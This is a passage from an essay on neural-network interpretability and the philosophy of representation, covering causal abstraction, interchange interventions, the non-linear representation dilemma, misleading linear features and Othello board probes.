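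| Source input (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 |
| Base input, with h₃ and h₄ from the source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, C = 1 |

The network outputs "no" for both inputs. When we run it on the base input but give h₃ and h₄ the values they take on the source input, it outputs "yes". The simple model predicts this, because the network is now combining a matching first pair with a matching second pair.

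### Grouping

To get from the network to the simple model, we group h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄. Both activations in a group are needed. Take the base input again, where h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0, and a source input whose second pair is (0, 1), where h₃ is 0 and h₄ is 1. The two members of the second pair differ from each other in both inputs, so swapping B₂ should not change the network's answer. The answer does stay the same if we copy both h₃ and h₄ from the source. But if we copy only h₃, both activations become 0 and the network acts as if the second pair matched.

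Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, show that this kind of simplification can always be built from three operations. We ignore some variables (here the whole g layer), merge others into groups, and merge values, as when (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "different". They illustrate why we merge values with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If someone has trained a bird to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" describes the cause better because it lets us predict correctly which other targets the bird would have pecked at.

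### Why trained networks needed a rotation

Grouping units works for a network that someone has built by hand to be readable. Networks that learn from data tend to spread each piece of information over many units, with several pieces sharing the same ones. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show what goes wrong with a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both its inputs are 1. It has two units:

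h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the layer contains the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and each unit depends on both.

Suppose we take h₁ to represent the first input and h₂ the second. On the input (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. If h₁ represented the first input, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, each new coordinate equals one input. We can then replace the first coordinate with its value from the second run and rotate forward again, which gives (0.60, 1.28), with a sum of 1.88. The network now outputs "true",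 as it should.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues then trained a network on the same-or-different task and used optimisation to search for a rotation under which interchange interventions had the effects that the three-step procedure predicts. The rotation they found worked in every case, but no assignment of whole units to the variables did. There is no reason to expect a trained network to keep one variable per unit, because the next layer takes weighted sums of the activations and can use a direction as easily as a single unit.

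Geiger, Harding and Icard call any redescription that loses no information a *translation*. Rotation is a mild example, and the definition allows much stranger ones. They describe a circuit that computes B₁, computes the final answer, D, directly from all four inputs, and outputs a copy of D. No variable in this circuit records whether the second pair matches. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when B₁ and D are equal, and it always has the value B₂ would have. In terms of the new variables, the circuit follows the three-step procedure. However, simple interventions become elaborate ones. To hold the first check at "same", we have to replace the rule for D with one that depends only on the second pair.

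Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit compares the second pair of objects. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that it implements the three-step procedure in a minimal sense, even though nearly any algorithm fits nearly any network if any translation is allowed. They think the hesitation is about whether the procedure explains the circuit well.

### Content from causal role

We can also use a procedure to work out what the steps between input and output are about. Geiger, Harding and Icard assume that the inputs and outputs already have content. Suppose A₃ and A₄ stand for the expressions on two faces and C for the answer. B₂ then carries information about whether the expressions match, and the procedure uses this information to reach its answer. B₂ can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and we set B₂ to 0, the model behaves as if they had different expressions and gives the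 wrong answer. So B₂ meets Harding's three conditions, and its content is "these two faces have the same expression".

In the hand-built network, h₃ and h₄ together play the same role as B₂, so together they have the same content. After the activation space is rotated, there may be no group of units that has this content, and the vehicle may instead be something like a region of that space. The vehicle is even harder to identify in the circuit that computes D directly, because the only change that corresponds to setting the first check is rewriting the circuit's rules.

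A variable can seem to have a causal role that actually belongs to something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. A simple model with a variable for the relation between those words (for example, that being a dog entails being a mammal) predicted the result of every interchange intervention correctly. But they could split the corresponding activations into one part for each word, so the network had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. They could not split the activations for "same" in the same-or-different network this way. So even if a model predicts every intervention correctly, that doesn't establish what a state represents unless the researcher has also tried more detailed models.

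The account also depends on large assumptions about the inputs. Pointing to the causal role of the states between a language model's input and output won't answer someone who doubts that the input tokens are about anything.

### A rival that copies the mistakes

Real networks make mistakes, so a simple procedure fits them only approximately. Suppose a network can recognise ten facial expressions, which gives 100 ordered pairs. It handles 99 correctly but treats a smile followed by a smirk as a match. It seems natural to say that the network misrepresents these two expressions as the same, and that this explains its wrong answers.

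But in a rival model, B₂ is 1 if the expressions are the same *or* if the first is a smile and the second a smirk. This model is right about all 100 pairs, so by the definition of causal abstraction, the network implements it and not the original procedure. If we accept the rival model, the network has made no mistake, which is Fodor's disjunction problem applied to models instead of labels.

Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate model to a more accurate one. They suggest two possible reasons for this preference. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, so that the less accurate model describes what the network is moving towards. Or the less accurate model might be simpler, and preferring simpler models might lead to better predictions in the long run.

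Neither reason is guaranteed to apply. If nothing corrects the network and it keeps confusing smiles with smirks in every new photograph, the rival predicts better on new cases as well as old ones. We might still call the confusion a mistake, but we would be relying on our own idea of the task.

### New cases as the test

Geiger, Harding and Icard think we could hardly ask for more than causal abstraction if we only wanted to explain how one fixed network responds to a fixed list of inputs. But researchers see a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it will handle other inputs, including after further training. Tasks such as summarising a text also have no precise boundaries. A good explanation should therefore let us predict what the network will do in cases nobody has tried.

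Suppose a child passes the same-or-different test with shapes and faces. If the child is following the three-step procedure and can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, the child should also pass with shapes and arrows, where the arrows replace the faces as A₃ and A₄. If the child fails, the state we had matched to B₂ represents at most sameness among faces, not sameness in general. This kind of prediction works only if the procedure corresponds to states that the system itself would use for new inputs. An artificial redescription that fits the old cases gives no reason to expect such a correspondence.

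Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether such explanations help predict the behavior of a real language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On five tasks, they tried to predict whether each of the model's answers would be correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had found that a language model answers such questions by comparing the price with each limit separately and then combining the results. When Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't matter, such as writing prices in lira instead of dollars, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%.

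Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions. The researcher takes the activations that correspond to one of the comparisons in the new question and copies them into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model has made the comparison in the usual way, the familiar runs should give the answers that the simple procedure predicts. The more often they do, the more likely the model's answer to the new question is to be right.

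Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned its answers, and an ordinary linear probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | What changed | Model's confidence (best version) | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
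|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price between two limits? | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who received the object? | Language of the names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Added distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

The probe had predicted better than counterfactual simulation on price questions in the familiar format, scoring 0.955 compared with 0.907. It evidently relied on something that stopped being informative when the currency changed. Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and raised the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods.

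This is good evidence that a map that passes causal tests can predict more than a map chosen only for its fit. But finding the right activations isn't enough. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the activations for the price comparisons, it scored only 0.693 on the new currency. The score also depends on the details of the method. The 0.856 in the table comes from comparing whole answers, and a version that compared only the first few tokens scored 0.624, no better than the model's confidence.

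The advantage also depends on knowing the procedure. It was small for the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law and share little beyond their multiple-choice format. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted success poorly, probably because the model computes them just as well when it goes on to answer wrongly. Huang and colleagues suggest that when two candidate maps do about equally well under interchange interventions, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts when the model will be right.

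An explanation can also carry over from one network to another. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that matching a proposed algorithm to a network doesn't guarantee that the network follows it, and that researchers have no systematic way to come up with candidate algorithms. They instead test whether two networks work in the same way, without specifying how either works. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on a task, then check whether activations are as similar between the two networks' variants as they are among variants of a single network.

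On the task of working out who received an object, pairs of language models from the same family had average scores of 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.92 for Pythia, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. Earlier researchers had found the same division by examining the models' parts. If the test is reliable, an explanation of how a Pythia model with 160 million weights does this task should also hold for one with 2.8 billion.

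### Content as a gloss

Geiger, Harding and Icard say that claims about representation are closely tied to what we want to explain. Frances Egan goes further and holds that content isn't part of the scientific theory. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (Egan, 2018), she treats vehicles as real physical states but says theorists assign them content for practical reasons.

Her simplest example is an adding machine. Two of its physical states together cause a third. If we interpret the first two as the numbers n and m, we can always interpret the third as n + m, so we say the machine adds. The causes and effects are all physical states, and the numbers belong to our interpretation of them.

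Egan applies the same idea to theories of vision and movement. Her "theory proper" describes the mathematical function a system computes, the steps it uses to do so, and which internal states normally vary with which things outside. According to Egan, this is enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Saying that a state represents an edge or a face adds an "intentional gloss", which connects the mathematics to the ability the theory is meant to explain, such as seeing what is where. The gloss also helps people follow the flow of information and can stand in for parts of a theory that nobody has worked out yet. In her Brains Blog précis of *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Egan adds that assigning content lets us assess states for accuracy.

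This gives Egan a quick answer to the dispute about whether a frog's brain state represents flies or small dark moving things. A scientist who wants to explain how the frog lives in its surroundings will say "fly", and one who wants to explain how its visual system works may say "small dark moving thing". Egan would presumably treat the three invented cities the same way. Suppose the layer tracks both longitude and newspaper mentions, and the network uses both. Even if two researchers agreed on every fact about the network, one studying how it answers questions about local time would say that the layer represents longitude, and one studying which cities it treats as famous would say that it represents press coverage.

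Richmond (2022) defends a similar view about computation in *How Computation Explains*. Richmond argues that computational explanations help scientists build clear models of the brain's causal structure, and that we can understand how they do so without a theory of what computation ultimately is.

### Does representation depend on our interests?

Many philosophers find this too deflationary. If content depends on a theorist's purposes, a network's states could switch from representing longitude to representing fame without any change in the network. A network that nobody was trying to explain would apparently represent nothing. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* objects that the view undermines the main reason for positing representations. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether Egan can combine realism about vehicles with a practical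 attitude to content.

A different objection is that Egan misdescribes the science. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues that in some areas of cognitive science, theories depend on content and don't use it just to make them easier to present. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, questions what would follow even if Egan were right about the science. If scientific explanations can refer only to causes, then of course they will leave out representation in the ordinary sense, but this doesn't show that representation is any less real than the things scientists do mention.

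Supporters of the explanatory view can reply that our interests determine which questions we ask but not the answers. Egan's own example is someone who wants to interpret a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index. Even if that interpretation would be useful, it is justified only if the states follow the market, which, barring coincidence, requires a causal connection between them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly argue that any way of dividing a network into meaningful parts is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. For example, if swapping two activations leaves the network's answer unchanged, that is evidence against the claim that they record whether a pair of faces match.

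This reply shows that we can't make a network represent whatever we like. It doesn't remove the dependence on our interests, though, because more than one description may pass the tests. If an experimenter rolls a lead pellet past a frog, "small dark moving thing" correctly predicts that the frog will snap at it, and "fly" doesn't. But in a pond with many flies and no pellets, "fly" explains why snapping keeps the frog alive. Both descriptions make predictions that could fail, and a scientist may reasonably choose between them according to whether she wants to predict what the frog will snap at or explain how snapping helps it survive.

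## Whether freedom in choosing the map makes the claim empty

On all four views, activations represent something in the world only if a suitable map connects the two. If researchers may use any map, a suitable one will nearly always exist, so almost any network will count as representing almost any quantity. Philosophers raised this problem about physics and computers long before researchers began fitting probes, and a theorem published in 2025 showed that it also arises for neural networks.

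### Newman's objection

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among physical things. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we can organise any collection with the right number of things to have a given structure.

Suppose the three invented cities lie in order from west to east, and we have three spoons. We pair each spoon with a city and define a relation R that holds between two spoons when the first spoon's city lies west of the second's. In set theory a relation is a set of ordered pairs, so R is as much a relation as "is longer than". Under R the spoons have the same structure as the cities, but we have learned only that there are three spoons. Someone who claims only that *some* relation among a network's activations matches the layout of the world has said equally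 little.

Russell conceded Newman's point but did not change his theory. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that he didn't need to, because he also held that we perceive some relations directly. Once perception has fixed a relation, it is a real question whether that relation has a certain structure. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, similarly distinguishes two readings of what Russell thought we know. On the first, we know only that some relations or other fit a pattern, and this knowledge concerns the number of things. On the second, we know the structure of the relations among those things, which is far from trivial. So a claim about activations escapes Newman's objection if it specifies the relation, but someone must then justify choosing that relation.

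### Programs in rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to computers in 1988, and John Searle did the same in 1992. Searle's example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's steps.

A simpler case is a program for a traffic light that alternates between red and green. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical state each second. If we map its states in the first and third seconds to "red" and its states in the second and fourth to "green", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. If such a mapping is all it takes to run a program, the rock is running the traffic light program.

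David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to run a program, a physical system must also match what the program would have done with other inputs. If the traffic light has a button for pedestrians, pressing it would have kept the light red, and nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Chalmers also required that when a program's state has several components, such as the cells of a memory, each component have its own part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, philosophers have generally presumed that such requirements would stop arguments like Putnam's.

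Causal abstraction, described in the previous section, includes both requirements. But it also lets researchers redescribe the activations before dividing them into parts, and this freedom is enough to make the argument work again.

### Four activation patterns and a lookup table

Suppose a network answers four yes-or-no questions correctly, and one of its layers, which has two units, produces a different activation pattern for each question. We toss a coin once for each question and write down the results.

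| Input | Activations | Right answer | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 1.2) | yes | heads |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.4) | no | heads |
| 3 | (1.5, 2.0) | no | tails |
| 4 | (2.2, 0.7) | yes | tails |

A map that looks up each activation pattern in this table always returns the matching coin toss. The four coins could have landed in 16 ways, and a lookup table exists for each outcome as long as the four patterns are all different.

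Interventions seem to offer protection, because the coin tosses had no effect on the network. But an algorithm could store the coin toss for the current input and check it against our list, giving the right answer if the two agree and the wrong one if they don't. In ordinary runs they always agree, so the algorithm answers exactly as the network does. The stored toss affects the answer only when someone intervenes on it.

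To show that the network implements this algorithm, we give each activation pattern two new coordinates and set both to the input's number. Input 1 becomes (1, 1), input 2 becomes (2, 2) and so on. The first coordinate stands for the stored toss and the second for everything else. An interchange intervention that copies the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 1 produces (3, 1). No input produces this pair, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for. Under the same intervention, the algorithm would store tails during a run on input 1, whose toss was heads, and would wrongly answer "no". We therefore let (3, 1) stand for unused activations from which the rest of the network reaches "no". For (2, 1) we choose unused activations that lead to "yes", because inputs 1 and 2 both came up heads.

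There are twelve such mixed pairs, and the activation space has infinitely many unused points, so we can assign a point to each pair. Every interchange intervention then has the result that the algorithm predicts, so the network technically meets the definition of computing with our coin tosses.

### The theorem

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that something like this is possible for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions. Its alignment map replaces a layer's activations with the same number of new coordinates. The map is reversible, so a researcher can translate the activations, swap some coordinates and translate back.

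| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| We could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | The inputs then leave nearly all of the activation space unused | Yes for text and digital images, but not for inputs made of arbitrary real numbers |
| Different inputs produce different activations at every layer | The activations have to identify the input | It holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring rounding |
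| At every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer | Mixed coordinates need somewhere to go | It can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer | Each variable needs its own coordinate, and the spare one preserves the other information | Yes for most reasonable algorithms and large networks |
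| The network solves the task | The network and the algorithm must agree when nobody intervenes | Researchers usually choose networks that do |

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. A line has more points than any list has items, even an endless list, so we can give every input a different number in each of the new coordinates. Any one coordinate then identifies the input. After a swap, we can tell from the coordinates which input supplied each of the algorithm's variables, and from that we can work out the algorithm's answer.

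The map then needs unused activations that lead to this answer. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so if one point clearly leads to "no", every point close enough to it does too. Even a tiny region around that point contains more points than any list can hold, even an infinite one. The mixtures that swaps can produce can be listed, so there is always an unused point in the region. The last step extends the map to the rest of the activation space.

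Sutter and colleagues call such a map an extreme form of overfitting, because building it requires perfect information about both the activations and the structure of the network. In our example, the coin tosses come from the list we used to build the map, and no one could recover them from the layer without that list. Li and colleagues allowed only simple functions because of this danger.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

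A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's prediction.

They began with the same-or-different task from the previous section, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, accuracy for the procedure that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. This suggests that the network no longer represents the two checks in a usable form by then. With nonlinear maps, which were small reversible neural networks, the drop disappeared and accuracy was close to perfect at every layer. The researchers' conclusion about where the network represents the two checks therefore depended on the kind of map they allowed. The most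 complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five attempts on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

The other main task used Pythia, a family of language models. The model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other person. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learn the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with randomly initialised models of every size at 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-weight models, which can't do the task.

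The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. The results are possible because the score counts only runs with an intervention, and in those runs the map can supply what the network lacks.

Training did affect how complex the map had to be. The 410-million-weight model starts to get the task right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and they improved roughly in step with the model's performance. Saying that the model represents who gave the mango once a simple map is enough would require deciding how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide this, which is the dilemma in their title.

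### Allowing only linear maps

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. With our four activation patterns, a linear map with a threshold can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible lists of coin tosses, so the restriction rules out little. It rules out much more when there are many inputs. In a layer with d units, linear maps can generally fit any yes-or-no labels for d + 1 patterns, but only half of all possible labellings for 2(d + 1) patterns, and the share soon becomes tiny as more patterns are added. For the largest Llama-2 model, the share reaches half at 16,386 patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark used 39,585 place names, far too many for a linear map to fit arbitrary labels. A linear map also can't send each mixture of coordinates to a point of our choosing, because its values at a limited number of points determine its values everywhere else.

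Sutter and colleagues tested the restriction on networks whose algorithm they knew. The task was to answer "yes" if pairs one and two both match, or pairs two and three both match. An equivalent procedure is to check that pair two matches and at least one of the others does. They trained one network to follow the first procedure and another to follow the second. Linear maps gave perfect accuracy for the procedure each network had learned, and only about 75% and 65% for the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that simple maps can tell algorithms apart when complex ones can't. But the training had forced each network to keep its variables in separate groups of units, which made them easy for a linear map to find.

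It is less certain that ordinary networks encode information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies in which linear maps picked out variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truth and grammar. Linear encoding is also plausible because a network can easily use information that is available through a weighted sum. But these studies assumed that any variables present were linear, so they can't show how many nonlinear ones researchers have missed. The outcome of training may also depend on the type of unit. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives equations for how such representations form. The result approaches that of a purely linear network under certain conditions with one smooth type of unit, but it can be very different with the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for any negative input.

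The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of symbols. They found that in some of them, each symbol had its own direction, and the size of the activation along that direction encoded the symbol's position. Suppose the symbol A adds 1 along its direction if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. The total can be 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1. A is in second place when the total is 0.1 or 1.1, and no single threshold separates these values from 0 and 1.

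Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, but a circle can lie in a plane in the activation space that a linear map can isolate. The Othello board seemed to need a nonlinear probe until researchers changed how they labelled the pieces. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model had a causal variable that only a nonlinear map could find. The best argument for linear maps is therefore that they have worked well so far in the models people most want to understand, though a variable that a linear map fails to find may still be there in another form.

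### When a linear map invents a feature

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a made-up rule that makes the verb singular if the subject is a man and plural if the subject is a woman. No competent model of English follows this rule. But suppose a layer has two units, g and n. Unit g is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and later layers don't use it. The network outputs "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both.

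Now we redescribe the layer with a linear map that loses no information:

p = g
q = n − g

To translate back, we set g = p and n = p + q. "The man" has p = −1 and q = 0, and "the woman" has p = 1 and q = −2. If we copy p from "the woman" into a run on "the man", we get p = 1 and q = 0, so n becomes 1 and the network writes "are". The verb becomes plural because, under this map, changing p while holding q fixed also changes n. The network never used gender, even though the result makes it look as if the woman's gender made the verb plural.

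*Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can create this illusion whenever one direction separates the inputs into two compact groups that are far enough apart and another direction steers the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Sutter and colleagues then found such a map for the man-and-woman rule in a real model, Pythia-1b.

They found a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one and gets 91. If the model did the same, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer to 81. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable, but a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on just two coordinates made the interventions work well. When the researchers deleted those two dimensions from the activations, however, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much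 as when they deleted two random dimensions. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model seems hardly to need this "carry variable" to add. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to change the sums by amounts other than ten, although carrying a one should change a sum only by ten.

Plotting the two coordinates helped reveal the problem. For subject-verb number agreement, inputs that produce "is" already lie in the region where interventions produce "is". For the false carry variable, one direction separated the two groups of inputs, but a perpendicular direction changed the answer. Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table, but researchers still have to show that the network itself connects the part of the proposed feature that distinguishes inputs to the part that changes the output.

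### Requiring a map that someone can learn

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so we could require that a claim's map be learnable from a reasonable amount of data before we accept the claim. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that Sutter and colleagues had difficulty learning the maps, even with multi-layered reversible networks. One part of the same-or-different experiment shows this difficulty well. For an algorithm that simply stores the first object, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, though the information seemed to be present in the activations.

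It doesn't describe the language task, where Sutter and colleagues learned perfect maps for untrained models from a million interventions. In one case accuracy stayed low for a long time and then jumped, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that no map could be learned. Learnability rules out the most extravagant maps. But if it were the only test, a network could come to represent something just because a researcher used more computing power.

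### Trying the map on new cases

Performance on new cases, the standard defended in the previous section, is a better test. In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-weight model with names that had not appeared when they fitted the map. The nonlinear map now failed on the untrained model but was still perfect on the trained one, where a linear map also did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently relied on particular names, much as our lookup table relies on its four inputs and has no entry for a fifth.

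This is the best evidence so far that the argument from arbitrary maps need not undermine claims about trained networks. But it depended on choosing the right new cases. New sentences with familiar names had revealed nothing wrong, so a researcher has to know which differences matter before running the test. The maps in *Parasite Features* also worked on test examples held back from training. A new sentence does not break the link that such a map creates between gender and the verb, so testing on new cases can expose a map that has memorised its examples but still miss one that joins two unrelated directions.

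### Requiring natural parts

Chalmers's demand for separate parts suggests that we should allow only parts the network really has. Even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't guarantee that we have found such parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that it doesn't establish where in the network each variable is. We could require a separate group of units for each variable and forbid any redescription. That would exclude the coin tosses, but also the trained same-or-different network in the previous section, whose two checks appeared only after a rotation.

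If we allow rotations but forbid lookup tables, we need a standard for which maps are natural. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* quotes Newman's prediction that Russell's defenders would retreat to a "much less tenable" distinction between trivial and important relations. The paper proposes a less subjective criterion, which lets us dispense with a construct that can be produced only from an earlier one. Our coin map fails this test because we needed the list of tosses to build it. But researchers also use an algorithm's answers when they search for a rotation, so the criterion would need refining to separate good maps from bad ones.

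Geiger, Harding and Icard add that naturalness would have to come from outside the usual theory of causal explanation, which is about control. Even the strangest of these maps fully meets the standard of control, because we can change one variable, leave the others as they were and get the output that the algorithm predicts. They suggest that we could read the theorem's proof as a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any suitable algorithm. We might be able to control a network in terms of coin tosses, but we would learn nothing from this about how the network answers questions.

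Sun and Toneva avoid choosing the parts by comparing networks with one another. They tested their method on hand-built transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list, and two looked for duplicates by counting. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, variants of the same program scored high, while the sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. So the method can give a negative result, which an unrestricted map can't. But it measures similarity by how well a linear function converts one network's activations into another's, so it depends on the same assumption as linear maps.

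### Fixing the content first

Russell responded to this problem by relying on relations that we already know from perception. Similarly, we could settle what a network's states are about before looking for an algorithm. A teleosemantic theory, for example, bases content on a history of selection. On that theory, training gave no state the function of recording our coin tosses, and the states of a network with random weights have no such functions. Both results would then concern only maps, not representation.

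This reply depends on a disputed theory of content and inherits that theory's difficulties over frogs and flies. The theory also must not derive the content of intermediate states entirely from their role in an algorithm. Otherwise the reply would be circular, because we would be using content to choose the algorithm when that content already depended on the algorithm.

### Theorems that capable agents contain models

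Some theorems seem to make all of this unnecessary by proving that any sufficiently capable agent must contain a model of its world. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby studied regulators, systems that keep some outcome as steady as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the thing it regulates. They called such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of that state. By this standard, a thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has a two-state model of the room.

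In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved the stronger result that an agent making nearly optimal decisions under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. Their proof recovers the model from the decisions the agent would make under different conditions, using no information about the agent's internals. The proof would apply equally to an enormous table of situations and choices, the kind of system that Li and colleagues see no use in crediting with a model.

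Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that neither theorem restricts the map from an agent's internal states to the model, or shows how the agent represents anything. Even if we know from a robot's behaviour that it must have a model of a room, we still don't know whether the activations at a particular layer represent the floor plan. With an unrestricted map, we could read the correct floor plan from any layer that gives each position of the robot a different activation pattern, but we could also read a floor plan with the furniture shuffled at random from the same layer.

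## Which description of the world the activations are matched to

Researchers who commit to linear maps and test them on new cases still have to choose the variables that describe the world. This choice can change whether the activations count as representing the world's state, as it did when researchers studying the Othello network labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. Yet anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other.

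### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played so far and learned to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time.

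Li and colleagues then fitted probes that labelled each square black, white or empty. At the best layer, linear probes mislabelled 20.4% of squares, little better than the 26.7% on an untrained network with random weights. Probes with two layers mislabelled only 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. They concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. But the two-layer probes could not compute the board accurately from the untrained network's activations, which is some evidence against this.

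In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. With these labels, linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let s be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of a disc is then the product of the two:

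s × t = 1 for a black disc, and −1 for a white disc

Black discs have (s, t) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so any weighted sum of s and t has the same average for both colours, and no threshold on it can separate them. A two-layer probe can combine s and t nonlinearly, which would explain why the first study needed one.

Part of any probe's accuracy comes easily, since a square is occupied if and only if someone has played on it or it is one of the four that start full. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures how much a probe adds to such simple information. The "floor" is the accuracy that simple facts about the input already allow, the "ceiling" is the accuracy that the full input allows, and the share of the gap that the probe recovers is

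(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the simple facts were which player had placed each disc, ignoring all later changes of colour. The ceiling is 1, because the moves determine the board. With the labels black, white and empty, the floor was 0.80 and the linear probe scored 0.74, so it recovered −30% of the gap. Someone who forgot that discs ever change colour would have done better. With "mine" and "yours", the floor was 0.81 and the linear probe recovered 92% of the gap. (The same check undermines one result on geography. The letters in the names of New York City places predicted 33% of the variation in their locations, and Gurnee and Tegmark's best probe explained 36%.)

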